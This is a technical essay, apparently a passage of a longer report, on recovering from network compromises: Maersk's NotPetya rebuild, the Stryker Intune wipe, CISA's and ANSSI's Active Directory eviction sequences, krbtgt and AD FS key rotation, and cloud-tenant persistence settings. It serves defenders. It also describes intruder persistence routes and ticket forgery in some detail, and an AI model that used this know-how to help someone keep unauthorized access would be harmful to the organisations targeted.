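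The two figures cover different amounts of work. Another Deloitte page about the project lists the servers, more than 60,000 laptops, a company-wide upgrade to Windows 10 and new security monitoring. Other milestones came earlier or later. Smith (2017), in *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack*, quoted Maersk's announcement on July 3 that it could reopen its key applications.

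| Time after the attack | What Maersk had restored | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | Key applications | Smith |
| 9 days | Active Directory | Dark Reading, reporting Powell |
| 10 days | 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications | Shepherd, reporting Snabe |
| 13 days | All global applications | Idaho National Laboratory |
| 5 weeks | Core systems, with over 60,000 laptops and new monitoring | Deloitte |
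| Nearly 2 months | Full recovery | Steinberg and colleagues |
| 3 months | The whole business "fully back online" | Infosecurity Magazine, reporting Banks |

Some applications evidently reopened before the directory was complete, which is consistent with the first few domain controllers going into service early. Powell was not proud of the nine days and said a company should aim for 24 hours. Banks estimated that the recovery would have taken up to four weeks longer without the surviving drive.

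Estimates of the cost vary more widely. Snabe put it at $250 million to $300 million, and the company gave the same range in its annual report, according to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. Some Maersk staff reportedly thought this was too low. Banks gave a figure of $350 million in 2019 and one of $700 million, excluding lost revenue, in 2025. These two figures are hard to reconcile, especially as Idaho National Laboratory attributes only $30 million of the $350 million to the recovery itself. The annual report's range is probably the safest to use, because Maersk gave it to its shareholders within months of the attack.

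### Why Maersk could trust its copy

The surviving domain controller was off when NotPetya spread, so the malware never reached its disk. If the power cut lasted 48 hours, as Banks said, the data on it was at most about two days old. Maersk did not face the usual choice between a recent backup that an intruder may have altered and an old one that is badly out of date.

Even with an undamaged disk, Maersk had to believe that nobody had tampered with the directory or copied its secrets before the power failed. That was a fair assumption because NotPetya spread automatically and destroyed what it reached within about an hour, which left little time for anyone to add accounts or change permissions quietly. Within three days, Maersk's staff and outside experts understood how the malware worked. They could then protect the rebuilt machines from it, and Deloitte's team checked more than 1,200 new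 server builds in ten days.

Attackers could still, in principle, have copied Maersk's directory before the destruction began. The infected M.E.Doc update, which had been on Maersk's server since June 22, contained a back door that let them collect data and run commands. From June 26, they could also have obtained a domain administrator's credentials, which would have let them make the copy. There is no public evidence that anyone did, and the attackers had thousands of other companies to choose from, but the power cut in Africa did not rule it out. Changing the password for every account would have been a sensible precaution even at Maersk.

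### The same copy after months of spying

Suppose a spy has had a domain administrator's privileges since January and added an account in March. In June, a power cut takes one domain controller offline, and two days later the spy destroys all the others. The surviving disk is intact and free of malware, as it was at Maersk. But until the power failed, that controller received every change made in the domain, including the spy's new account. If the company rebuilds from it, the account will appear on every new domain controller.

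The disk also holds the same secrets as every other domain controller, including any that the spy has already copied. Being offline for two days protected the data from anything that happened during that time, but not from anything that happened in the previous five months.

Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* does not fill this gap. On the page about identifying the problem, Microsoft warns that the guide gives no security recommendations for recovering a hacked or compromised forest, even though the page's own examples of forest-wide failure include a rogue administrator and malicious software on domain controllers. The guide can help a victim of either get the directory running again, but the victim needs other advice on whether the directory is safe to use.

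In one of Microsoft's examples, which is close to the spy's case, an outsider has obtained the contents of a domain controller, or a backup of one, but has not used the leaked credentials to change anything in the directory. Microsoft advises that the organization may need to reset the passwords of all users, computers and service accounts, and of the trusts between domains, rather than restore the database or reinstall its domain controllers. Maersk, by contrast, needed a restore because its servers were gone, although its secrets had probably not been stolen.

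### Stryker and destruction through device management

On March 11, 2026, attackers did similar damage at Stryker, an American manufacturer of medical equipment, with a tool the company already used. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they wiped thousands of Stryker's devices through Microsoft Intune, a cloud service that lets administrators manage employees' computers and phones and erase lost ones. Handala, a group backed by Iran, claimed responsibility.

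The security company SOCRadar summarized reports that the attackers had compromised an administrator's account and created a new Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a Microsoft tenant. It also repeated the news site BleepingComputer's figure of nearly 80,000 devices wiped in three hours, which came from a single unnamed source. If these reports are right, the attackers did not need malware that spread from machine to machine, as NotPetya did, because each device accepted a command that appeared to come from its own administrators.

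Like Maersk, Stryker put its customers first. It prioritized its ordering and shipping systems, and sales representatives took some orders by hand in the meantime. In early April, the company announced that its manufacturing network was fully operational (NeuroNews, *Stryker’s global manufacturing network now “fully operational” following cyberattack*, 2026). MedTech Dive (2026) reported that Stryker expected a material effect on its first-quarter results but not on its forecast for the year.

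Stryker's recovery differed from Maersk's because its attackers had held administrative access and might still have it, whereas NotPetya could not log back in after Maersk had rebuilt. Reinstalling the laptops would have achieved little if the attackers could order Intune to wipe them again. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) accordingly described two tasks, regaining the company's own access and removing the unauthorized party.

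Stryker also had trouble establishing the extent of the attack. On March 16, Stryker (2026) assured customers in a letter that the attackers had deployed no malware and that the event had affected only its internal Microsoft environment. A week later, it revised its account of the malware. A regulatory filing quoted by Boardroom Alpha later described disruption to the corporate network "including but not limited to the Microsoft environment".

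## Evicting an intruder from Active Directory

A human intruder with administrative access can react to what staff do, as NotPetya could not at Maersk. The intruder can read the recovery plan, add a new account while staff are deleting an old one, and copy a new key soon after somebody creates it. The order of the work matters a great deal as a result, and two government agencies have published detailed sequences. CISA issued its eviction guidance, AR21-134A, on May 14, 2021, for federal agencies whose networks the SolarWinds intruders had exploited. ANSSI published the English version of its pivot procedure in March 2025.

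### How CISA prepares an eviction

AR21-134A has three phases, pre-eviction, eviction and post-eviction. CISA lists the steps an agency must take and insists that they be done in the stated order, but leaves the technical method to the agency. It gives reasons for only part of that order, though most of the other reasons can be inferred from what each step does.

After mapping its trust boundaries, which every later step has to cover, the agency traces the credentials the intruder could have taken. It lists every password and key stored or used on the Orion server and identifies the systems those credentials gave access to. If it can't confirm that all use of those credentials was harmless, CISA tells it to assume the intruder holds the most powerful administrative credentials on that server.

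Next, staff look for forged SAML tokens, traces of the intruder's known methods, and unauthorized changes to routers and firewalls. A router can run on one set of settings while storing another to load at the next restart. Staff have to audit both sets, since a later step restarts these devices.

Hardening comes after most of the investigation. Staff remove firewall rules that nobody can justify and restrict connections between employees' computers. An intruder may well notice these changes, so making them first could prompt the intruder to switch to methods the agency's investigators were not looking for. Finally, staff record how the directory connects to the cloud tenant, including a setting they will need if they want to restore the connection after cutting it.

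Every computer that needs updating should stay switched on as much as possible during the eviction, so that it receives the changes to Active Directory and staff can confirm that it has restarted. This is difficult with laptops in employees' homes. When these laptops connect, CISA suggests confining them to a small, separate part of the network until staff have checked them.

### From disconnection to reconnection

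The eviction begins when the agency disconnects its network from the internet for three to five days. This interrupts the intruder's commands to any malicious programs inside the network. The agency disconnects first because the later steps would reveal the eviction to a watching intruder, who could respond if still connected.

An agency may disconnect only the affected machines if it can identify every compromised computer and account that has internet access. CISA warns that an intruder who has stolen many credentials often looks like an ordinary user, so few victims of a total compromise could meet that condition.

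Staff then change the krbtgt key twice. In a large network, each change can take a long time to reach every domain controller, so starting early saves time. While they wait, staff remove the malicious programs and back doors found during preparation. They leave the routers and firewalls alone until both key changes are complete, because restarting these devices could interrupt the process. They then compare each device's software with the manufacturer's known good version, reload the software if possible and restart the device.

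Staff also remove any second login factor they cannot account for. Otherwise, an intruder who had registered a phone or hardware key to an employee's account could still pass the second check after the employee changed the password.

Rebuilding machines comes before replacing passwords because an infected computer could capture a new password as soon as somebody typed it. CISA calls for rebuilding any computer that the intruder altered, though this may be unnecessary if the intruder only read data on it. Staff must also treat every system that an exposed account later accessed as compromised, so the number of systems to deal with can grow quickly.

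Administrators then regain control of Active Directory and the sign-on server. They set up dedicated workstations for administrative work, create separate accounts for different administrative tasks, and give every computer a different local administrator password. They can then replace nearly every other secret in the organization without typing the new ones into a machine the intruder might control.

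CISA has the agency wait until this point to separate its cloud tenant from the on-premises directory and clean the tenant. The delay keeps the directory from easily reinfecting the tenant. But an intruder elsewhere can still use a forged token to sign in to a cloud service after the office network is disconnected, so an agency that had found forged SAML tokens would have good reason to start the cloud work sooner.

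Near the end, staff clear the internet addresses stored on each machine, in case some lead to the intruder's servers, and restart all servers and workstations. Restarting discards old tickets held in memory and makes each machine load its new settings. Until the eviction is over, staff also set computers to change their own passwords every two or three days instead of every 30.

Responders then check that each task is complete on every relevant system and account, and keep unfinished machines off the network. Senior leaders receive an assessment of the remaining risk before deciding whether to reconnect, because any surviving malware can then contact the intruder again.

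### Why the krbtgt key must change twice

A domain controller tries to decrypt a login ticket with the current krbtgt key, then with the previous one if that fails. *Kerberos Golden Ticket Protection* (Soria-Machado, Abolins et al., 2016), a guide from the EU institutions' computer emergency team, concludes that a forged ticket becomes invalid only after administrators have replaced both stored keys.

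Keeping the previous key prevents a key change from locking everyone out. Employees hold tickets that last ten hours by default, and a new key takes time to reach every controller. In the meantime, each controller must be able to read tickets that the others issued with the old key.

Domain controllers accept tickets made with either the current krbtgt key or the previous one. If an intruder has copied the current key, tickets forged with it still work after administrators replace the key once. The controllers reject those tickets only after a second replacement. Each domain has its own krbtgt key, so administrators must replace the key twice in every domain.

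Suppose that administrators begin at 08:00 on a Saturday and that a new key takes an hour to reach every controller.

| Time | Event | Keys the controllers accept | Does a ticket forged with K₀ work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Administrators create K₁ on one controller | K₁ and K₀ on that controller; K₀ and the key before it elsewhere | Yes |
| 09:00 | K₁ has reached every controller | K₁ and K₀ | Yes |
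| 19:00 | The last genuine tickets under K₀ expire; administrators create K₂ | K₂ and K₁ on one controller; K₁ and K₀ elsewhere | Only on controllers that lack K₂ |
| 20:00 | K₂ has reached every controller | K₂ and K₁ | No |

Microsoft requires a wait of ten hours between the changes because that is the default lifetime of a ticket, or longer if the organization has set a longer lifetime. In this example, the ten hours start at 09:00 because a controller that had not yet received K₁ could have issued a ticket with K₀ at 08:59. The intruder can therefore use K₀ for up to 12 hours after administrators start to replace it.

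### How long to wait

Specialists disagree about whether to wait ten hours between the two KRBTGT password changes. Shaikh and Garg, two Microsoft engineers, write that the wait may greatly reduce disruption but may add nothing to security. A US Defense Department rule for Windows Server 2025, reproduced in EventSentry's *Microsoft Windows Server 2025*, favors two changes in rapid succession when an organization suspects a compromise, even though this forces users and applications to log in again. FRSecure's *KRBTGT Password Reset Guide* rejects rapid changes under any circumstances. It warns that they can disrupt replication between domain controllers, and that staff may destroy evidence when they reboot servers to get logins working.

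Part of this disagreement comes from treating replication and ticket lifetimes as one problem. The new key has to reach every controller before the key is changed again. If one controller held K₂ and K₁ while another still held K₀ and the key before it, neither could read the other's tickets. Controllers also use Kerberos to authenticate to one another when they replicate data, so the outdated controller might never receive K₂.

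Waiting for employees' tickets to expire is less important. It saves people from logging in again, which matters little in an organization that has gone offline and is about to restart every computer. *Steal or Forge Kerberos Tickets* (2020), from the American nonprofit research organization MITRE, offers a sensible middle course in which administrators change the key, force replication, and then change the key again. *Domain of Thrones* (Shyne and Prager, 2023) recommends confirming between the changes that replication has finished. To address FRSecure's concern about evidence, investigators can copy the memory of important servers before anyone reboots them.

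According to ADSecurity's *Active Directory Security Tip #8*, most forests still use an old krbtgt password. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025) warns that if nobody has ever changed the password, the account may depend on outdated encryption, and changing it could then cause replication problems. It is better for administrators to discover this during preparation than on the first day offline.

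### If the intruder is still on a controller

Now suppose the intruder still has access to a domain controller at noon on the same Saturday and copies K₁. At 19:00 administrators create K₂, but the controllers still accept K₁ as the previous key. The intruder can keep forging tickets for any user until somebody changes the key again, while staff who have counted two changes believe they have finished. If the intruder still has access on Sunday, they can copy K₂ as well.

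Even after staff have removed an intruder from every controller, the intruder may be able to return during the wait. Until 19:00, the intruder can use K₀ to forge a ticket as a domain administrator, with enough privileges to get back onto a controller and copy K₁. This is probably the best argument for disconnecting the network before changing the key.

To be sure the intruder is shut out, administrators must change the key twice after the intruder has lost access to every domain controller. Shaikh and Garg write that Microsoft's recovery teams change the key after making sure that all back doors are closed. They add that changing the key will probably not, on its own, keep out an attacker who has already succeeded once. CISA has agencies change the key before they remove the back doors, so its procedure relies on the disconnection to keep the new key safe.

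### ANSSI's pivot procedure

ANSSI reduces this danger by having staff clean the directory and renew its secrets on an isolated copy. Its example covers a forest with a single domain and an organization that can accept an interruption. ANSSI recommends shutting down the whole information system first, because some applications may suffer lasting damage if they run without a domain controller. Microsoft's Exchange mail servers, for instance, may be unrecoverable. The operation then has eleven steps:

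1. Install a new, fully updated server as the pivot domain controller and isolate it from the working network.
2. Move all special roles to one existing domain controller, confirm that it has received all the directory's data, and shut down everything else.
3. Copy the directory from that last controller to the pivot.
4. Cut the pivot off from the last controller.
5. Inspect the pivot and its network traffic for signs of compromise.
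6. At the same time, clean and harden the directory on the pivot until it reaches the required level of security.
7. Meanwhile, install new servers to replace every old domain controller, giving them the old names and network addresses.
8. Copy the directory from the pivot to the first new server, which takes over all the special roles.
9. Remove the pivot from service as a domain controller and dispose of it securely.
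10. Turn the other new servers into domain controllers and copy the directory to them from the first one.
11. Reopen network connections and restart the organization's systems.

The special roles are duties that only one domain controller performs at a time, such as allocating blocks of identifiers for new accounts. Staff move these roles to one domain controller so that they can switch off the others without losing anything the directory needs.

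Copying the directory to the pivot is the most delicate part, because it connects a clean server to one the intruder may control. Analysts record the traffic and look for anything besides ordinary replication, such as a malicious script, a change to an account or an attempt to break into the pivot. They also compare the pivot's system before and after the copy and examine any differences. ANSSI notes that staff can also transfer the data without a network link.

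While cleaning the directory, staff remove dangerous permissions and policies and set up new accounts and secure workstations for administrators. They also renew the secrets that give control of Tier 0. Staff must still change the krbtgt key twice, but they should be able to do so without a ten-hour wait between changes, because the isolated pivot has no other controller to update and, with the organization shut down, no employee has a ticket worth preserving.

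By the end, the pivot holds the organization's new secrets, so staff can't just store or reuse it. It is also the only new server that has been in contact with an old controller. Discarding it removes anything that reached its disk during the copy, but a malicious entry in the directory data would already have spread to the other new servers.

### Keeping old and new systems apart

ANSSI requires that a domain controller never be in service at the same time as its replacement. Domain controllers send changes to one another. If an old controller ran alongside the new ones, an intruder on it could add an administrator account that would spread to all of them. The old controller would also receive the new krbtgt key and the hash of every new password.

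Someone may still switch on an old domain controller by mistake after the eviction. Changing the krbtgt password twice gives some protection because, according to Microsoft, it prevents another domain controller from replicating with an old krbtgt password.

The same reasoning applies to the domains of a forest, which ANSSI wants responders to treat simultaneously. Suppose a company rebuilds its head-office domain one weekend and its factory domain the next. The two domains share a secret that lets each accept the other's users. Shyne and Prager warn that an intruder who has taken this secret can regain privileged access even after administrators have changed the krbtgt key, because the forest's most senior administrators can administer every domain. The intruder would have a week to re-enter the clean domain from the factory domain. Some organizations have several forests and may have to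 rebuild more than one.

### What each order risks

Disconnecting the network, as CISA instructs in AR21-134A, keeps the intruder out, but a program already on a domain controller can keep running. It could save the new krbtgt key and send it to the intruder when the network is reconnected. CISA has staff remove known malware and reinstall altered machines, but they change the key before finishing either task, and an undiscovered program might survive both. An overlooked connection, perhaps through a contractor's network, would expose the new key even before the network is reconnected.

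An agency could reduce this risk by changing the key twice more after rebuilding its domain controllers. In the example above, that would add only about half a day, even with Microsoft's full wait between changes.

AR21-134A repeats the 2020 alert's call for full reconstitution, but none of its eviction-phase steps explicitly requires replacing every domain controller. An agency could complete every step and still keep an old controller on which it had found no sign of tampering.

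CISA's sequence has the advantage of disabling forged tickets early, which helps if the disconnection is incomplete. It also has staff reinstall infected computers throughout the network before employees choose new passwords. ANSSI's pivot procedure deals only with Tier 0, so when the network reopens, an employee may type a new password into a computer that the intruder still controls. Responders move on to the rest of the network later, working from the clean Tier 0. This delay is tolerable as long as administrators never use Tier 0 accounts on ordinary computers.

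Time pressure increases the risk that a pivot will carry over a malicious permission. The organization has to stay shut down while experts search the directory, so managers may press them to finish before they are satisfied.

For Tier 0, ANSSI's order is safer after a total compromise because the new secrets never need to exist on the old domain controllers. CISA's plan is more complete for the rest of the network. An organization could reasonably combine the two by following CISA's sequence but using a pivot instead of changing the krbtgt key on the old controllers.

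### When to act

Responders also have to decide when to begin the eviction. Suppose investigators have found malware on two servers and could disconnect the network tomorrow. If the intruder has a back door on a third server, they may return after the network reconnects and, knowing they have been discovered, will probably use methods that are harder to detect. If the investigators watch for another month, they may find the third server, but the intruder can keep reading email, add more back doors or start destroying systems.

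CISA favours investigating first, within a time limit. It puts a substantial investigation before the disconnection and warns that incomplete work leaves an organization at substantial risk of long-term, undetected intrusion. It gave agencies until July 16, 2021, or 90 days after they discovered further activity by the intruder, to finish the phases that applied to them. The July deadline fell seven months after CISA's first alert about the campaign.

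Watching an intruder for longer does not always uncover everything they did. The SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for longer than many organizations keep the detailed logs that investigators need, according to MIT Technology Review. Once those logs are gone, further monitoring can show what an intruder is doing now, but it may never reveal a back door left a year ago and unused since.

An organization can limit the damage in the meantime. ANSSI's overall sequence starts with containment, which slows the intruder and gives defenders time before they take back Tier 0. For example, a company might move its most sensitive files offline while investigators are still tracing the intruder's access. The intruder may detect this, so the company should be ready to begin the eviction at short notice.

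The method of rebuilding also affects how long responders need to watch. Those who plan to clean the existing servers have to find every back door first, but teams that plan to replace every Tier 0 machine and secret don't need to know which domain controllers contain malware, because they will discard them all. They still have to find malicious changes in the directory's data, but they can do this on the pivot, after cutting off the intruder. A team with new servers and a rehearsed plan can therefore act earlier.

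Delaying eviction is hard to justify if the intruder is about to destroy systems or is taking something the organization cannot replace or make secret again. A short delay is more reasonable if the theft is limited and investigators are still finding new back doors every day.

### Days offline and months of rebuilding

In March 2021, CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* warned leaders to expect several days without the internet and an eviction that would be "costly, highly challenging, and complex". After reconnection, CISA's AR21-134A allows about 60 more days to give the remaining administrators dedicated workstations and tighten their privileges. CISA expected these changes to disrupt operations too, and told agencies to plan tests for anything that might break.

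Full recovery takes much longer. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told MIT Technology Review that most of the agencies undertaking a complete rebuild would need 12 to 18 months. He distinguished the short-term work of removing the intruder and closing their entry points from a longer "strategic recovery". The 18 months covers both, so it does not imply that agencies expected the intruder to stay in their networks throughout. Wales made this forecast about two months before CISA published AR21-134A.

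### CISA's Eviction Strategies Tool

On July 30, 2025, CISA released free software, which MITRE developed under contract, to help responders draw up such plans. In the announcement, Jermaine Roebuck, CISA's associate director for threat hunting, said that organizations had struggled for years to identify the right steps and put them in the right order.

CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* describes a tool with two parts. COUN7ER is a database of countermeasures for use after a break-in, with more than 100 entries at its release. Playbook-NG is a web application that matches those countermeasures to what responders have found. Responders can describe the intruder's actions in their own words or select them from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of intruders' techniques. They can export the resulting plan to Word, Excel or other formats.

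They can also start from a template for a known group or type of attack. In CISA's *Create Playbook from a Template*, the template for Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, contains 37 techniques and 39 countermeasures.

The database's entry on the krbtgt key cites AR21-134A and recommends checking the health of replication, then changing the key twice, at least ten hours apart. It does not include removing the intruder from the domain controllers before changing the key, so a team that used the entry alone could lose the new key to an intruder still on a controller. More generally, a plan that starts from detected techniques can miss an undetected back door, unless a template happens to include the right countermeasure.

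The krbtgt entry is still at version 1.0, dated March 14, 2025, and CISA does not appear to have announced a revision of the tool since releasing it.

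## Taking back a cloud tenant and its sign-on trust

An organization can rebuild Active Directory and still have an intruder in its cloud tenant. It can't reinstall the servers that check the tenant's logins, search their disks or replace the root keys that sign the tenant's tokens, because the provider runs those servers and holds those keys. The organization controls only the tenant's settings, and an intruder who has been an administrator may have changed any of them.

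Intruders keep their access to a tenant mostly through settings rather than malware. They might add a credential to an application or let an outside partner administer the tenant. Antivirus software detects neither change, and both survive even if staff reinstall every computer in the organization. Administrators can export lists of the tenant's applications, roles and domains and check them line by line, which makes the search easier in one respect. But a malicious entry may look like hundreds of legitimate ones, and staff often need logs to find out who made it and when. Microsoft's incident response team recommends keeping identity logs for two years or more.

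### Cutting the links to the old network

Microsoft describes two main ways a compromise can spread from an office network into a cloud tenant. The first is federation, which lets an intruder with the token-signing key log in to the cloud as any user. The second is account synchronization, which copies users and groups from Active Directory to the tenant, so an intruder who alters a group on the office network also alters its cloud copy. If that group has an administrative role in the tenant, the intruder can become a cloud administrator without the token-signing key.

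Responders who end only the federation leave synchronization open as a route into the tenant. They also need to pause synchronization, or at least make sure no synchronized account or group has a privileged role. Since June 2026, Microsoft has blocked one such attack, in which an intruder edits an Active Directory account so that it takes over a privileged cloud account. The block does not cover unprivileged accounts, which may still give access to a great deal of email.

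Once federation ends, the tenant has to check employees' credentials itself. If the intruder copied the password hashes from Active Directory, employees need new passwords or hardware keys, which the organization should issue through the same careful enrolment it uses on its own network. While synchronization is paused, new employees' accounts may not reach the cloud if the personnel system creates them in Active Directory first. Staff also have to turn on the cloud's own password policy, because the tenant sets synchronized passwords never to expire and relies on Active Directory to enforce expiry.

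### Administrators the old directory cannot change

Next, responders create cloud-only administrator accounts, which exist in the tenant and have no counterpart in Active Directory, so nobody can change their passwords or roles from the old network. Responders do this from a clean workstation and protect the accounts with hardware keys or another phishing-resistant second factor. Microsoft's incident response team advises against giving the accounts mailboxes, which would expose them to phishing emails. Staff then remove administrative roles from every synchronized account and change the passwords of emergency accounts, which organizations keep in case ordinary logins fail.

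People in several roles besides Global Administrator can take over the tenant, so their accounts need securing too. A Privileged Role Administrator can appoint a new Global Administrator, a Privileged Authentication Administrator can reset an existing one's password, and a Domain Name Administrator can add a federated domain. In one case Microsoft's team handled, an attacker persuaded a service desk employee with the Privileged Authentication Administrator role to change a Global Administrator's second factor. The attacker then reset the password and took control of the tenant.

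In another case, attackers broke into an internet-facing server that copied user records between business systems. They found credentials there for a service account with Global Administrator-level rights. Such a server belongs to Tier 0, but few organizations would think to protect it as carefully as a domain controller.

### Settings an intruder can leave behind

The new administrators can then work through the places where an intruder may have left a way back in.

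| Setting | What it can give an intruder | What staff check |
|---|---|---|
| Federated domains | Logins approved by a sign-on server the intruder runs | Each domain's login settings and signing certificates |
| Service principals | A login as an application, with no second factor | Every credential and the application's permissions |
| Application consents | Mail or files, through an application that a user approved | Consents that cover mail, files or the directory |
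| Guests and partners | Access from a tenant the organization does not run | Guest accounts and partners' administrative rights |
| Mail rules | Copies of an employee's messages | Forwarding rules, delegates, folder permissions and linked phones |
| Login devices | A way to pass the second check or reset the password again | Second factors, recovery details and computers joined to the tenant |

A review of employees' accounts would not reveal credentials that an intruder has added to service principals. When the SolarWinds intruders added such credentials, they looked for applications that could already read any user's email, according to Microsoft. An application can have several valid credentials at once, so replacing the one that the organization's own software uses leaves the intruder's in place. Staff have to delete every credential they can't account for, then replace the genuine ones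 in case the intruder copied them.

An employee can also let an outsider in by approving a malicious application that asks to read their mail or files. That approval stays in place after the employee changes their password, so staff have to withdraw it separately.

Partner access is easy to overlook because it may date from an old licensing agreement. Under an earlier Microsoft arrangement, a customer that accepted a reseller's invitation gave the reseller Global Administrator rights in its tenant. In several cases that Microsoft's incident response team investigated, attackers phished an account at the partner and used that account's rights to create a Global Administrator account in the customer's tenant. Neither company knew the relationship still existed.

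Staff should check recovery details as well as second factors. If an intruder has replaced an employee's recovery phone number with their own, they may be able to reset the password soon after staff change it. An intruder may also have joined a computer to the tenant. In one of the team's cases, attackers did this with an ordinary employee's phished account, and a faulty policy marked their machine as meeting company standards. This let them open the employee's Microsoft 365 data, where they found a privileged account's credentials in an email.

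### When to revoke tokens

Even after these repairs, an intruder may still be logged in with a token issued earlier, so staff have to revoke all tokens. Doing this before securing the administrators' accounts achieves little. If staff revoke every token at noon while an intruder still controls an administrator's account, the intruder can log in again at 12:05 with the administrator's password and a phone they registered as the second factor, and the provider will issue new tokens. The revocation will have forced every employee to log in again and alerted the intruder to the response.

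CISA's eviction guidance tells agencies to secure their privileged accounts, revoke all tokens, and then clean compromised mailboxes and review the tenant's settings and applications. Revoking tokens at this stage removes an intruder who depends on a stolen session before the long review begins. But during the review, an intruder could still obtain new tokens with a login device that staff don't know about. Revoking all tokens again after the review would therefore be sensible, since the only real drawback is another round of logins.

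Revocation mainly prevents renewal, so a short-lived token may keep working until it expires. It also doesn't disable an application credential that the intruder added, which the intruder can use to request new tokens without logging in as a person.

### Why one new certificate is not enough

An organization that keeps its federation has to replace its token-signing certificate, which contains the public key that other services use to check the sign-on server's signatures. Microsoft warns that replacing the certificate once leaves the old one working, so an intruder who stole the old signing key can go on forging tokens. The overlap is meant for routine maintenance, when it gives services time to switch to the new certificate before the old one expires.

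Many organizations run Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), Microsoft's sign-on server. It signs with a primary certificate and can hold a secondary one in reserve. Microsoft's emergency procedure replaces the primary immediately, creates a new secondary and then copies both to the tenant. In the example below, the intruder has stolen the private key for certificate C₀.

| Step | Certificates on the sign-on server | Certificates the tenant accepts | Does a token forged with the stolen key work? |
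|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | C₀ | C₀ | Yes |
| Staff make C₁ the primary certificate | C₁ | C₀ | Yes |
| Staff create C₂ as the secondary certificate | C₁ and C₂ | C₀ | Yes |
| Staff update the tenant | C₁ and C₂ | C₁ and C₂ | No |

The stolen key works until the last step because the tenant checks signatures against its own record of accepted certificates. The krbtgt key differs because domain controllers both issue and check the tickets. Other services that trust the sign-on server, such as an outside payroll provider, may have their own copies of C₀. Staff have to update every one of these services, or the intruder can still log in to the ones they missed.

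By default, AD FS promotes the secondary certificate to primary after five days. Logins may then fail at any service that has only C₁, so staff should give each service both certificates or turn off automatic promotion. Finally, staff revoke tokens again, because the intruder may have used a forged login to get a genuine session.

### Rotating, rebuilding or dropping federation

Rotating the certificate twice is the least disruptive option, since employees can keep logging in as before. It works only if the intruder has already lost access to the sign-on server. Otherwise, the intruder can copy the new key too, as with the krbtgt key. Microsoft therefore tells organizations to regain control of their own network before rotating.

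An organization can instead replace its AD FS servers with new ones, which also gets rid of any malware on the old machines. However, the new servers still check employees against Active Directory, and a domain administrator can usually take control of them. Because the new servers are no more trustworthy than the directory, the organization should build them after the eviction. Staff still have to make sure the tenant and other services no longer accept the old certificate.

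Dropping federation makes the stolen key useless in the tenant, even if the intruder is still on the office network. Microsoft calls this the highest-assurance approach for an organization that has lost control of its token-signing certificate. It also takes the most planning, because employees need credentials that the cloud can check, and any application that relied on the old sign-on server needs another way to log them in.

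CISA recommends avoiding federation whenever possible, and Microsoft's incident response team strongly recommends retiring AD FS for good. The advice is more persuasive because CISA, unlike Microsoft, has no commercial interest in moving customers to Microsoft's cloud login service. After a total compromise, an organization should probably drop federation at least until it has rebuilt Active Directory, and restore it only if an important application can't work without it. Dropping federation makes the organization more dependent on the cloud provider, which matters if someone steals the provider's own keys.

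### Repairing the tenant or moving to a new one

An organization that doubts it can find every malicious setting might prefer to start again in a new tenant. Staff can copy mail and files there and recreate the accounts. The new tenant starts without the old one's federated domains, service principals and partner rights, so the intruder's changes to those settings carry over only if somebody recreates them.

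Accounts get new identifiers in a new tenant, as they do in a new forest, so staff have to reassign permissions. Employees have to register their second factors again, and their computers have to leave the old tenant and join the new one. An internet domain such as example.com can belong to only one tenant at a time, so the organization has to plan when to move its email addresses. Staff also have to register each application again and configure every outside service to trust the new tenant.

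Some of the intruder's access may survive all this work. Staff rushing to get an application running may give it the same excessive permissions as before. A database password the intruder copied still works if the application keeps using it, and a migration tool that copies whole mailboxes may copy their forwarding rules too.

Public guidance issued after SolarWinds focuses on repairing the existing cloud tenant. CISA called for full reconstitution, but the cloud steps in its eviction guidance are for reviewing and cleaning that tenant. According to Microsoft's recovery guidance, many customers created a new tenant as an isolated workspace for the response team, but the guidance includes no example of a victim replacing its main tenant. Microsoft adds that an organization can regain control with high confidence even if its investigation is incomplete, but doing so significantly affects the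 business, so in its experience most organizations choose to repair what the investigation finds.

Repairing the existing tenant is probably better for a large organization with good logs. A new tenant makes more sense for a small organization with few applications, or for one where the intruder has permanently deleted so much that little remains to repair.

### How far Storm-2949 reached

In May 2026, Microsoft described an intrusion in which a group it calls Storm-2949 moved from a few employees' accounts to much of an organization's cloud. The attackers tricked employees, including IT staff and senior leaders, into approving password resets. They then registered their own device as the second factor, which locked out the real users.

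The attackers also tried to add a credential to a service principal, but the account they were using lacked permission. They took over three more accounts and copied files from every account they controlled, once downloading thousands in a single action.

Some of the accounts also had powerful roles in Azure, Microsoft's platform for running customers' servers and databases. One user owned a key vault, a store for the passwords and keys that applications need. With that user's rights, the attackers read dozens of secrets from the vault in four minutes. Microsoft believes these included the credentials for the organization's main production application, whose password the attackers then changed. Other secrets gave them access to a database. They also obtained keys to several storage accounts and copied large volumes of data from them over several days. They installed remote-control software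 on some virtual machines.

Microsoft does not describe how the victim recovered, but the attack indicates what the recovery had to cover. Resetting passwords and removing the attackers' device would have dealt only with the employees' accounts. The storage keys worked without a user login, so revoking users' tokens would not have disabled the keys. The organization also had to replace the secrets from the vault and any certificates copied from its servers, undo the network rules that opened storage to the attackers' addresses, and clean or rebuild the virtual machines. The attackers deleted their changes to the database's firewall when they finished, so staff needed logs as well as current settings to see everything the attackers had done.

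### What a tenant backup can restore

Microsoft now offers a built-in backup of Entra ID. According to Petri's *Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery Helps Organizations Restore Critical Identity Data*, Microsoft began a public preview in March 2026 and later released the service to all commercial customers, extending the backup history from five days to seven. The service makes one backup a day, which even the most powerful administrator cannot alter or delete. However, a Global Administrator can start a restore, so an intruder who still has that role could use the backup to reverse the defenders' repairs.

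Before restoring, staff can generate a report comparing a backup with the current tenant. If they go ahead, the service reverses supported changes and moves accounts or applications added since the backup into a recoverable deleted state. Microsoft estimates that reversing 500,000 changes can take up to 30 hours. The service cannot recover anything an intruder has permanently deleted, and it does not cover mailboxes, files or Azure resources. It would therefore have helped with only a small part of the damage Storm-2949 caused.

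Microsoft's list of what the service can restore also leaves out application credentials, domains' federation settings and consents given by individual users, which are among the settings that matter most after an intrusion. Restoring a deleted application brings back its secrets as they were when it was deleted, according to Microsoft (2026). A secret that an intruder had added could therefore become usable again.

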